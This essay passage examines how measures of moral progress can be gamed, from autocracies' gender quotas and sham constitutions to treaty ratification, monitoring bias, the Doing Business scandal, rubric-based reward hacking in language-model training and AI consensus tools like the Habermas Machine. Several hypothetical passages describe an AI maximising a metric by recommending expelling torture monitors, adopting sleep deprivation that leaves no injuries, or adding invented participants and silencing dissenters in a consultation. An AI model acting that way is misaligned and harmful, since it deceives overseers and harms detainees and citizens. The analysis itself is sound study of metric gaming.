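In Bjarnegård and Zetterberg's other cases, the reform is often useful to the ruling party in some further way:

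- Tanzania's ruling party has repeatedly increased the number of seats reserved for women. Parties fill them after the election in proportion to their votes, which disadvantages an opposition party whose supporters mostly live on two islands.
- In 2004, Bangladesh's governing party raised the retirement age of Supreme Court judges to keep a chief justice it favoured. It made the change more palatable by adding seats for women to the same constitutional amendment.
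- Cameroon created a ministry for women and an advisory committee in 1997. The ministry never had much of a budget, and the committee met three times in twelve years.

Reserved seats appeal to such governments because they carry little risk. In many autocracies, women legislators are more loyal to their parties than men are, since they have fewer other ways into politics. Rwandan women do hold those seats, so an auditor who checked the count would find it accurate.

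Bjarnegård and Zetterberg largely infer the rulers' motives from the timing of reforms and from who benefited. The evidence that outsiders reward the reforms is more direct. Bush, Donno and Zetterberg (2023), in *International Rewards for Gender Equality Reforms in Autocracies*, surveyed 108 people who work in foreign aid and democracy promotion. The respondents compared pairs of invented countries that held elections but were "not politically free", and said which was more democratic and which should get a new aid programme worth $50 million a year. The researchers varied the countries' features at random so that they could separate the effect of each one.

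A law that made it easier for opposition parties to compete raised a country's chance of being seen as the more democratic by 43 percentage points. A law guaranteeing women equal rights to property, inheritance and employment raised it by 23 points, and reserving 30% of parliamentary seats for women raised it by 10. The law on women's economic rights also increased support for sending aid, but the quota had no significant effect on that support.

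The professionals gave the least credit to quotas, the reform that is easiest to count. Interviews suggest that they had doubts about how autocracies put quotas into practice. They gave more credit to the law on economic rights, although they had no information about whether anyone enforced it. Only 12% of the people invited took part, and just over half of those who did were Swedish, so other aid workers might judge differently. But the incentive seems real. Consistent with it, Democracy Paradox's *How Autocrats Instrumentalize Women's Rights* (2023) reports that autocracies that depend heavily on Western aid pass more women's rights reforms than others, while avoiding the electoral reforms that would threaten their hold on power.

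If a donor replaced these professionals with an automated index that counted seats, it would lose their scepticism. An AI advising the recipient government could then work out which reform would gain the most points for the least political risk, and it would probably recommend a quota.

### Two river rulings, a robot and a lobster

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* received royal assent on 20 March 2017, and its declaration that the Whanganui River is a legal person took effect some weeks later. On the day of the assent, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand gave the same status to the Ganges and the Yamuna. India was therefore ahead by a count of recognised entities, with two rivers to New Zealand's one.

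The New Zealand law also provides most of the other parts of standing. The Whanganui has two guardians, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other on behalf of the Crown. They must act in the river's interests and can take part in legal proceedings that affect it. The river owns the parts of its bed that the Crown used to own. Officials who make decisions about the river under certain other laws must take its status into account and explain in writing how they did so. *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, from Te Arawhiti, the government office for relations with Māori, describes a fund of 30 million New Zealand dollars for the river's health, which the guardians administer.

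The Whanganui River has probably come as close to effective standing as any river, but nobody needs its guardians' consent to take, dam or divert its water. An authority considering an application to do so may treat the guardians as an affected party, but doesn't have to. Existing property rights and permits also remain in force.

The Indian ruling gave the rivers guardians too, but they were three officials who already had other jobs, and the court created no dedicated fund. The state government appealed, pointing out that the rivers also flow through other states and worrying about who would have to pay if they flooded. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July. Two of the three guardians were officials of the government that had asked for the suspension, so it was unlikely that anyone would oppose it on the rivers' behalf.

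The Saudi government announced at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017 that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot made by Hanson Robotics. It didn't explain which rights the robot had gained or who could claim them on its behalf. Saudi women were still forbidden to drive. Bjarnegård and Zetterberg note that when the government lifted that ban the following June, it was also imprisoning women who had campaigned for the right to drive. Both the robot's citizenship and the end of the driving ban made headlines around the world, but only the end of the ban gave anyone a right they could use.

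Animal sentience laws can add a great many beings to an inclusion count at once. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all vertebrates except humans, as well as octopuses, lobsters and their relatives. Its duties fall almost entirely on the government, which must maintain an expert committee. The committee may report on whether ministers have paid "all due regard" to how a policy could harm animals' welfare. A minister must then respond to Parliament within three months, but doesn't have to change the policy. Other statutes make cruelty to animals a crime, but this one didn't itself change how anyone may catch or cook a lobster. It gave lobsters a small amount of influence on decisions by requiring a response that a minister might otherwise have avoided giving.

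### When new members weaken protection for others

Recognizing beings whose moral standing is doubtful can make things worse for those whose standing is clear. This happens when recognition brings a share of something scarce, such as money, court time or officials' attention. The robot Sophia's citizenship didn't have this effect, because it gave Sophia nothing that anyone else needed.

Suppose the law in the invented example requires the government to divide its budget of 20 equally among all recognised groups. With two groups, each gets 10, which is just enough for effective standing. If an AI then persuades the government to recognise a third kind of being, perhaps one with only a small chance of having any interests at all, each group gets about 6.7. The count of recognised groups rises from two to three, but the number with effective standing falls from two to zero.

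The count gives the new member a full point regardless of how likely it is to be capable of suffering. Weighting each point by that probability would be more sensible, but it would also give people a reason to manipulate the probability estimate.

This argument needs care because opponents of inclusion can use it against any group. A nineteenth-century male trade unionist could have complained that protecting women workers would stretch the factory inspectors too thinly. If a being really can suffer, excluding it to protect existing members' shares may be the worse mistake, and the government can sometimes enlarge the budget. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that whoever extends standing should find out what the new member will draw on and who already depends on it, since a rising count does not measure either.

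### Whether nominal standing can become real

Defenders of symbolic inclusion argue that a status can be useful later even if the government that granted it was insincere. Members of a group named in a law can quote that law to officials, and a politician who has accepted a prize for equality may find it awkward to refuse the next demand.

Uganda offers some evidence that women's gains in parliamentary seats can lead to substantive reform even under an authoritarian government. Women in the parliament of 2006 to 2011 helped to pass laws against domestic violence, human trafficking and genital mutilation. Bush and colleagues cite research that attributes those laws partly to the growing number of women members and their active caucus, and they caution against overly cynical conclusions. Bjarnegård and Zetterberg, who are more suspicious of autocrats' motives, accept that more women in parliament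 can under some conditions lead to higher spending on public health and fewer maternal and infant deaths. *How African Autocracies Instrumentalize Women Leaders* similarly warns against dismissing such measures as window dressing, even though it describes how Uganda's president appointed women to the highest offices after a brutal election.

The opposing evidence mostly concerns what happened to the people who might have used the new status. Algeria's government expanded women's rights while restricting women's organisations' access to foreign funding. In Cameroon, the new official bodies hindered independent women's groups and the ministry's own progressive staff. The Loop's *Autocratic backsliding in 'gender-washing' regimes* grants that legal reforms may start a longer process of social change even under repression, but argues that repressing civil society makes their implementation less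 likely. Outside pressure can also weaken. One scholar of Rwanda, whom Bjarnegård and Zetterberg quote, thinks its gender policies have made it easier for foreign diplomats to overlook the government's abuses.

These cases are compatible. Nominal standing seems to grow when someone independent of the government can use it, as Uganda's caucus did to some extent, and to stay nominal when the government controls or silences everyone who might use it. No study here compares enough countries to establish this, but it would explain why the same kind of reform has such different results. It also suggests that animals and rivers depend even more on their guardians, because they can't organise on their own behalf.

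An AI that maximizes the count has a reason to prefer standing that stays nominal. In the invented example, a recognised group that later wins effective standing costs the government another 9, which would have paid for nine more recognitions. The AI would therefore favour beings that are unlikely ever to make a claim, such as robots, and domestic workers with a union would be among the last it recognised.

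## Rights that exist on paper while protection declines

A country's score on rights depends on what the scorer chooses to check, even though formal rights seem harder to fake than recognition alone because they give their holders a claim against somebody. An institute rating how well countries protect people from torture could check whether the constitution forbids it, which shows only what the drafters wrote, or whether the government has ratified the United Nations Convention against Torture, which shows what it has promised other states. The institute could also use a checklist that covers whether inspectors can enter prisons and whether detainees can see a doctor, though a country might pass with inspectors who give a week's notice. Or it could ask experts to read reports about the country's police and rate the country on a short scale. Only the experts are trying to judge how much torture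 takes place, and they mostly know about the torture that somebody managed to report.

The clause and the treaty are the easiest of these to improve, since neither requires a government to retrain or punish any police officers. If the rating counted them, an AI told to raise it would start with them.

### Constitutions that promise more than governments deliver

According to *Three trends in constitutional rights protection*, the average number of rights in national constitutions rose from 20 in 1946 to 42 in 2016, and some constitutions now protect consumers, animals and natural objects. Governments' treatment of people also improved gradually over most of that period, on an index that combines 13 human rights datasets. So protection hasn't generally declined as constitutions have added rights, but these averages don't show whether the countries that promised more were the ones that improved.

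*Sham Constitutions* (Law and Versteeg, 2013) compares the rights that countries promise in their constitutions with how well they protect those rights in practice. According to *The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023), Law and Versteeg checked 729 constitutions from 188 countries for 15 rights, ranging from freedom from torture to education. They gave each country up to one point per right for how well it protected that right. A country's score is the points it earns on the rights it promises, divided by the number of rights it promises. A country that promises twelve rights, fully protects three and ignores the other nine scores 0.25.

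Law's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (2012) ranks Sudan's constitution as the worst sham, followed closely by Zimbabwe's. Uganda's isn't among the worst 25, although a Ugandan law lecturer had just called it an illusory law. Law adds that countries that promise little don't rank too badly, however they behave. *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China* lists China among the 25 worst shams in 1986, but by 2006 among the 25 weakest constitutions, which promise and deliver little.

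This makes the score a poor target. The country that scores 0.25 could raise its score to 1 by deleting its nine broken promises, without making anyone safer.

Gutmann and colleagues built a newer database that partly closes this loophole. It covers 14 constitutional rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. A country scores 1 for a rule it promises and follows, 0 for one it promises and breaks, and 0.5 for one it doesn't promise. A government can still gain half a point by deleting a promise it breaks, or by writing down a right it already respects. The database is more useful as evidence than as a target. It shows that compliance rose mainly around 1990, when the Cold War ended, and that governments comply more when the constitution allows a head of state to be dismissed for violating rights.

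New rights may even weaken old ones. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue that a longer list of rights gives governments excuses to ignore the ones they dislike. For example, a government that wants to close a newspaper could cite a new right to personal honour. Chilton and Versteeg explore this with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, cross-country data and a case study. If they are right, an AI that raises a rights count by proposing new clauses could reduce protection even when each clause is good in itself.

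### Whether ratifying a treaty changes anything

A treaty adds some outside monitoring to a government's promise. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, examined 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and the political representation of women. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't. She then controlled for influences including wealth, war, democracy and the previous year's record to test whether ratification made any further difference.

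For most of the worldwide treaties, ratification made no statistically significant difference. Where it did, ratifying countries had worse records than she would otherwise have expected. But the result for the Genocide Convention appeared only when she allowed for fixed differences between countries, and the one for the Convention against Torture only when she didn't. The result for the Inter-American torture convention held either way. No treaty was reliably associated with better practices across all the countries that joined it, though full democracies that ratified tended to have better records than expected.

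Hathaway explains the pattern by noting that ratifying a treaty both creates a legal obligation and announces a government's position. If other governments reward the announcement but hardly check what the government does, it can ratify to relieve the pressure for reform. She doesn't claim to have shown that treaties cause abuse. Governments with bad records may be more willing to ratify, and ratification may expose more of their abuses.

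In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) also found that countries that had ratified more of six United Nations treaties had worse repression scores, even after controlling for wealth, population, trade, democracy and past repression. Their data covered 153 countries from 1976 to 1999, and they scored repression on a five-point scale, mostly from the US State Department's annual reports. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. But the estimated effect halved and was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for differences between years and left out past repression.

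Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found better human rights records in countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. They use the phrase "paradox of empty promises" to describe how governments ratify treaties for show and activists then use those treaties against them. Membership may partly reflect how free a society already is, and a single measure of democracy can't fully capture that freedom.

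Beth Simmons reached a more favourable conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that earlier studies had averaged over many countries where a treaty could hardly matter, because people in stable democracies mostly have the rights already and people in stable dictatorships can't safely demand them. She found improvements, including less torture, mainly in partial or new democracies, where lawyers can cite a ratified treaty in court and campaigners can quote it as a promise. Chilton and Versteeg reached a related conclusion about constitutions in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). Rights that organisations exercise, such as the rights to form unions and political parties, make more difference than rights that individuals must defend alone.

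Simmons and Hathaway both found that the effect of ratification depends on the country, though they disagree about which countries benefit. An index that awards a point for ratification treats all ratifying countries the same, including dictatorships where ratifying has almost no consequences for the ruler.

### Monitors who become stricter

All studies that compare treaties with practice depend on records of abuses. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors such as Amnesty International and the State Department now look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. As a result, the same conduct could earn a country a worse score in 2000 than in 1980.

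Suppose a country's police torture 1,000 people one year and 600 people a decade later. If monitors discover 30% of the first year's cases and 50% of the later year's, they report 300 cases both times, even though torture fell by 40%. A government can also create a false improvement by expelling the monitors. If the police still torture 1,000 people but monitors now discover only 10% of the cases, the reported number falls to 100. An AI rewarded for reducing reported torture would have a reason to recommend expelling the monitors and little reason to recommend an honest complaints office, which would probably raise the reported number.

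To correct for stricter monitoring, Fariss combined the usual scores with records of mass killing, which researchers revise as new evidence emerges. He assumed that the standard for recording mass killings stayed constant, while allowing the standard for the other scores to change. He estimates that governments' respect for human rights has improved since the late 1970s, and that countries that ratified the Convention against Torture have better human rights records than those that did not.

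His argument may explain why Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's result weakened when they allowed for differences between years, since doing so removes the effect of any tightening of standards that applied equally to all countries. They had checked for a related problem by comparing State Department reports on a random sample of 15 countries from before and after ratification of the torture convention. The reports didn't grow systematically longer or more detailed about torture, but the comparison couldn't rule out a gradual change in what counted as torture.

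Fariss's correction has its own problems. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) replaced all the scores for lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and still obtained his improving trend, so the trend came from the decline in mass killing. When they gave all the measures similar influence on the result, they found no improvement. *Three trends in constitutional rights protection* uses an index of the same general type, so the gradual improvement it describes may depend on the same assumptions.

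Mass killing is the worst of these abuses, and a decline in it would be enormous progress by any standard. But we can't infer from such a decline that the police in an otherwise peaceful country have stopped torturing suspects. The uncorrected scores probably understate improvement, but nobody knows by how much.

### Abuses that move out of view

Monitoring can also change which abuses officials commit. If outsiders count one kind of abuse, officials can switch to another kind that serves the same purpose but isn't counted. The score then improves, although the victims may be no better off.

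Darius Rejali's *Torture and Democracy* (2007) describes how torturers switched to methods that leave few or no marks, such as electric shocks, forced standing, sleep deprivation and some uses of water. Whipping, burning and breaking bones leave evidence that a victim can show to a journalist or a judge. Rejali traces many of the less visible methods to police and soldiers in democracies such as France, Britain and the United States, including their colonies. He argues that torturers adopted them because a free press, courts and voters were watching. When human rights organisations began monitoring the rest of the world more closely in the later twentieth century, authoritarian governments increasingly used the same methods.

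This evidence is historical, so it can't isolate the effect of monitoring as an experiment could. Torturers also learn methods from one another, and those methods spread for reasons other than concealment. Monitoring may have prevented some torture altogether, so Rejali's argument doesn't mean that it is useless. But a count of injured detainees would have overstated the improvement. The switch also made it harder for victims to complain, because without scars they are less able to convince anyone.

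The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 "except as a punishment for crime", and forced labour similarly continued in another form, convict leasing. Southern states arrested large numbers of black people for vagrancy and other minor offences, and leased prisoners to mines, railways and plantations. Conditions were often lethal. A company that leased a worker had even less reason than a slave owner to keep him alive, because it could lease another. Alabama, the last state to lease its prisoners, stopped only in 1928.

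Anyone who scored the United States by its constitution would have recorded the end of slavery in 1865 and no change afterwards. They would have captured an important improvement, since abolition freed roughly four million people, far more than convict leasing affected. But they would have missed the forced labour that continued under the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for punishment of crime, and the lost chance to end forced labour completely.

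An AI could discover such a switch without intending to conceal abuse. Suppose a police ministry rewards an advisory system for a high rate of solved crimes and few recorded injuries. The system compares interrogation schedules and finds that keeping suspects awake for two nights produces more confessions and no additional injuries. Its reward doesn't distinguish this from a real improvement in police work. Adding sleep deprivation to the list of abuses would remove that option, but the system could still recommend any other method the list omits.

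### Pressure on the people who compile the score

Governments can also pressure the compilers of an index, and the compilers may want something from the governments they score. The best-documented case is the World Bank's Doing Business index, which measured regulation rather than moral progress but, like many rights measures, relied on experts' knowledge of national rules. Starting in 2003, the Bank asked lawyers, accountants and others how long it took a standard company to register, obtain permits and enforce contracts, and it later ranked countries by the results. Governments set explicit goals for their rank, such as India's goal of reaching the top 50.

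The index often described rules better than practice. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), compared the index's estimates with company managers' answers in other World Bank surveys. The time the law appeared to require was a poor guide to how long procedures actually took, because many companies negotiated exceptions with officials.

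In 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business index after finding irregularities in the data. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in 2021 that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership, raising China's rank from 85th to 78th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China's, for more capital. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition, which displaced Jordan as the most improved country. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when China's data were changed, rejected the findings about her own role. The Bank ended the index in September 2021.

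The people who altered these data worked for the organisation that published them, so they went further than the authorities in Goodhart's remark, who only ignored manipulation. Some rights measures are easier to manipulate than others. V-Dem, which supplies Gutmann and colleagues' data on practice, draws on more than 3,500 country experts, so a government would have to influence many people to change its scores much. But Gutmann and colleagues criticise V-Dem's general question about whether the executive respects the constitution, because nobody knows what criteria the experts use. Some experts even rated compliance in years before a country had a national constitution. With criteria this unclear, outsiders will struggle to tell an improper change from a difference of opinion.

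### AI systems graded against written principles

An institute might hope to avoid these problems by replacing its experts with a language model that applies published criteria. AI developers already do something similar when they train models. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles and those judgments help train another model. Some of the principles Anthropic published in 2023 drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Many developers now use rubrics, which list weighted criteria for a particular question. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

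Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable rubrics remain when used as rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and scientific questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a cheap model that often misapplied the criteria, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit all three stronger models rejected.

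With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges made much the same kinds of errors. In about a third of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only some parts of a criterion. In others, it credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a passage that was merely on the right general topic. A judge scoring rights protections could similarly credit a law for providing "an independent and prompt investigation of complaints" when the law provides only an investigation.

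A better judge removed most of these errors, but the rubric itself was incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three stronger models to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original, untrained model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.9 for conciseness and one for overall quality.

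The composition of the rubrics suggests why. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on whether its claims were correct or whether it avoided something undesirable. During training, the model went from meeting 28% of the criteria about what to include to meeting 43%, but it met slightly fewer of the others. Performance fell on what the rubrics barely measured, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument predicts. The imbalance isn't limited to machine-written rubrics, since HealthBench, whose rubrics doctors wrote, gives about 76% of its weight to things an answer should contain.

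Rights may be especially vulnerable to Goodhart effects because many of them require that something not happen. A rubric for a law on police detention can easily reward clauses on lawyers, medical examinations and a complaints procedure. It is much harder to list every provision that would make those clauses useless, such as an emergency power in an annex or a rule that complaints go to the officer's own commander. An AI trained on such a rubric could learn to draft laws that contain every listed safeguard but still protect detainees badly.

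None of these questions concerned rights, so the percentages don't show how often an AI would produce such a law. The judges of overall quality were also AI models, which may share mistakes that human experts wouldn't make. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, and they acknowledge that the link between the rubrics' composition and the lower quality is a correlation. The result most relevant to rights is that the same models reached opposite verdicts with and without the list. If legal reviewers behave similarly, an institute could learn a lot by asking some to apply its criteria and others only to say whether the law would protect a detainee.

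Researchers have begun to develop remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures gaming by comparing the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family. During training, it removes a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model never optimizes the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that remedies applied during training leave the rubric's defects in place, and it tries to repair them before training. For rights, this repair seems more important, because removing criteria at random can't add a missing one. If a rubric on torture covered only whips and burns, a model trained on it would never lose points for recommending sleep deprivation.

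## Agreement produced to satisfy a consensus measure

An institute that doubts its own checklist of rights could ask the public instead. If nine in ten people call a law on police detention just, including people who agree about little else, their agreement may be better evidence that the law is just than any checklist. The institute could measure agreement as the share of people who endorse a judgment, the spread of their answers on a scale, or the number of opposed groups in which most members approve. An AI rewarded for agreement can improve all of these measures, but the quickest ways to do so destroy the value of agreement as evidence.

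### Why independent agreement is evidence

When people who reason separately reach the same answer, one possible explanation is that the answer is right. Huemer uses this reasoning to defend liberal values. He thinks custom, self-interest and indoctrination distort moral judgment differently in different places, so errors should make societies' values diverge. Yet many societies have become more liberal over the past few centuries. On his account, a minority in each society sees past the local distortions and pushes for reform, and the reforms are similar because the reformers are responding to the same moral truths.

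The philosopher Jeroen Hopster rejects that last step in *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2020). Societies could have converged because their economies and technologies did, because people absorb the values of those around them, because they learned similar lessons from history, or because large trading societies need norms that let strangers cooperate. People also remove inconsistencies from their own moral views, which they can do whether or not there is a moral truth to discover. Some of these causes reflect well on liberalism even if Huemer is wrong, but a society that copies its neighbour's constitution doesn't provide independent evidence for the values in it.

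Social scientists have known about this difficulty since 1888, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented correlations between the customs of some 350 peoples. Francis Galton asked him how many of those peoples had developed the customs independently.

A standard formula gives the size of the problem. Suppose n people estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much weight a law should give to the suffering of hens, and suppose there is a right answer. Each estimate is the right answer plus an error. If every error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average estimate has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A group of people with independent errors would be just as accurate with only this many members:

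n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between people's errors is r = 0.1, 1,000 opinions carry the weight of about 10 independent ones. A million would still count as about 10, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Since r measures only the correlation between errors, opinions lose no weight if people agree because each of them has noticed the same relevant fact.

A measure of agreement improves as the opinions' weight as evidence falls. The expected variance of the answers within the group is σ²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between people's errors, so people agree more closely when their errors are correlated. At r = 0.1 the standard deviation of their answers is only 5% smaller than with independent errors, which few analysts would notice, but the opinions have lost 99% of their weight as evidence. An AI that maximizes agreement has a reason to raise r as high as it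 can.

People may still do better to discuss moral questions than to think about them alone, because discussion can make their errors smaller as well as correlated. If five people's errors are independent, the average of their judgments has a fifth of one person's error variance. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.5, the average becomes more accurate only if discussion also cuts each person's error variance to less than a third of what it was. A good exchange of reasons might achieve that, but deferring to the most confident member makes the group's errors correlated without making them smaller.

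### Raising agreement without convergence

Suppose a government consults 1,000 people about banning cages for laying hens, and 600 support a ban while 400 oppose it. The government wants a national consensus and asks an AI to raise agreement to 90%.

| Way to raise agreement | What the AI could do in the consultation |
|---|---|
| Make the statement vaguer | Ask whether hens deserve decent treatment |
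| Narrow the question | Ask only whether caged hens should have clean water |
| Exclude or silence dissenters | Hold the meetings at hours when farmers are working |
| Encourage public conformity | Publish each answer beside the person's name |
| Add fake participants | Submit answers from invented citizens |
| Persuade everyone in the same way | Give everyone the same one-sided briefing |

Measured support can rise without anyone thinking about hens. If half of the opponents stay away, it rises from 60% to 75%, and with 3,000 invented supporters it reaches 90%.

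Vaguer wording is harder to condemn, because a compromise often needs some vagueness. One check is to ask supporters and opponents of the ban what the agreed statement would require of a particular farm. If they give the same opposing answers as before, the statement has hidden their disagreement. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a report on a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of people, describes something similar. It compares ten ways of producing a consensus statement, using two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the agents' opinions and giving a policymaker something to act on.

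Pollsters have long narrowed the questions they ask, and they can do so without intending to deceive. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recall the sociological criticism that polls partly create the public opinion they report, because respondents have to answer questions that someone else has framed. A pollster chooses a framing once or twice, while an AI can test hundreds on small samples and keep the one that divides people least.

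In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explains conformity through "preference falsification", his term for misrepresenting one's wants because of social pressure. In his account, each person weighs the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the damage to their reputation, and the damage depends on how many others are already speaking out.

An example modelled on Timur Kuran's article *Now Out of Never* (1991), about the East European revolutions of 1989, shows how little public agreement can reveal about private opinion. Ten people live under a government that nine of them dislike. One opposes it openly regardless of what the others do. Two more will join once 20% of the group openly opposes it, and one more will join at each 10-point step from 30% to 80%. The tenth will not join. Open opposition is stuck at 10%, so the government appears to have 90% support.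 Suppose one of the two people waiting for 20% becomes slightly braver and needs only 10%. She joins, which brings in the next person, and the process continues until nine of the ten oppose the government openly. Measured support has fallen from 90% to 10%, although only one person's willingness to speak out has changed.

Kuran adds that people who hide their preferences also hide their reasons. Others then never hear the arguments against the apparent consensus, and some may come to believe in it sincerely. An AI that published names to raise agreement about hens would therefore damage both the measure and the public's reasoning, the two harms that Campbell's law describes.

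### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a system whose purpose is to help people agree. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), whose lead author is Michael Henry Tessler. The system works on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

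1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion with reasons. The members don't talk to one another.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts a set of candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner, as if the members had held an election.
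5. The members rank a few such winners themselves, and then write critiques of the one that does best.
6. The system drafts new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner, and repeats the simulated election. The members rank the revised statements and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs and elects any candidate that a majority prefers to each of the others. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), each simulated election in 2024 had 16 candidates, and the members then ranked the winners of four such elections. Tessler and colleagues' later paper gives 32 candidates as an example.

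The 2024 study involved 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, in groups of up to five. They preferred the machine's statements to those of people acting as mediators, and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. The preference was fairly narrow, at just over 56% according to Zaghouani (2026) in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. Revised statements received more approval than first versions, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort participants had spent on them.

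Groups were also less divided after the exercise than before it. Tessler and colleagues found that only showing participants one another's opinions didn't have this effect, so something about the mediation mattered. When they repeated the exercise with a demographically representative British sample, different groups shifted in the same direction on certain topics.

To find out whose views the statements reflected, the researchers converted each opinion and each winning statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then estimated how much each opinion contributed to the winning statement. In the first round, majorities and minorities had influence roughly in proportion to their size. After the critiques, minorities had more than their share. If the AI had secured agreement by ignoring dissenters, minorities would have had less than their share.

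These are good results for a mediator but much weaker evidence of moral improvement, because the system is designed to put combining opinions fairly ahead of judging their substance, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. Five people who start out with the same prejudice would get a clear, informative and widely endorsed statement of it. All five would also read the same statement, so they would share any errors it contains. The researchers did check whether biased statements had pulled participants' views toward the bias, and found no statistical relationship.

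The design does give members less reason to falsify their preferences, which is one of the easy ways to raise agreement. Members write privately, and the system doesn't have to attribute a view to anyone. In surveys afterwards, they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

### How strongly it selects

When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, the simulated election turned out to be most responsible for the high endorsement. The machine does well largely because it drafts many statements and keeps the one with the best predicted reception. That makes predicted endorsement a target in the sense used here, and the formula for best-of-n selection gives a rough figure for the optimization pressure. With 32 candidates it is

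ln 32 − 31/32 ≈ 3.47 − 0.97 = 2.50 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. The ministry that picked one housing policy out of 1,000 applied about 5.9 nats. With 16 candidates, as in 2024, the figure is 1.84. The members' own choice among four winners raises the total to somewhere between 2.5 and 3.2, depending on how closely their rankings match the machine's predictions.

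So the selection is moderate. If predicted endorsement follows a normal distribution, the best of 32 statements lies on average about two standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000. With more computing power, a developer could draw a million candidates and apply 12.8 nats of selection without changing any other part of the design.

But the figure leaves out the optimization from training. The developers had trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, so its ordinary drafts were already unusually agreeable. The 2.5 nats also don't show whether the machine has passed the point at which higher predicted endorsement stops meaning better statements. In the overoptimization curves described earlier, that point varied with the reward model, and nobody has located it for group statements. Because the formula treats the Schulze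 winner as the best on one fixed ranking, its result is an upper limit for each simulated election.

The members' vote is a safeguard that the reward models in those experiments lacked. If the machine wrongly predicts that members will like a statement, they can rank it last. But the vote offers no protection when members really do endorse a statement because it says very little.

The statements were informative in groups of five, but Tessler and colleagues think that simply enlarging the groups and optimizing for endorsement might produce short, bland ones. If each person independently has a 90% chance of accepting any specific claim, everyone in a group of five will accept it 59% of the time, but everyone in a group of 100 will accept it only about 0.003% of the time. The machine doesn't require unanimity, but fewer specific claims will pass as a measure comes closer to requiring it.

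One proposal is to divide large groups up. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and a machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. But a minority of 100 people with one member at each table would be outnumbered nine to one at every table, and its view might not reach the second level.

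### Minorities and the voting rule

Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. The favourable results for minorities in 2024 were averages over many groups, so they don't guarantee a favourable result in any one group.

In their example, a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one to all of them. The Schulze method then elects the insulting statement. The 99 neutral drafts count for no more than one would, because the method is designed to ignore exact duplicates.

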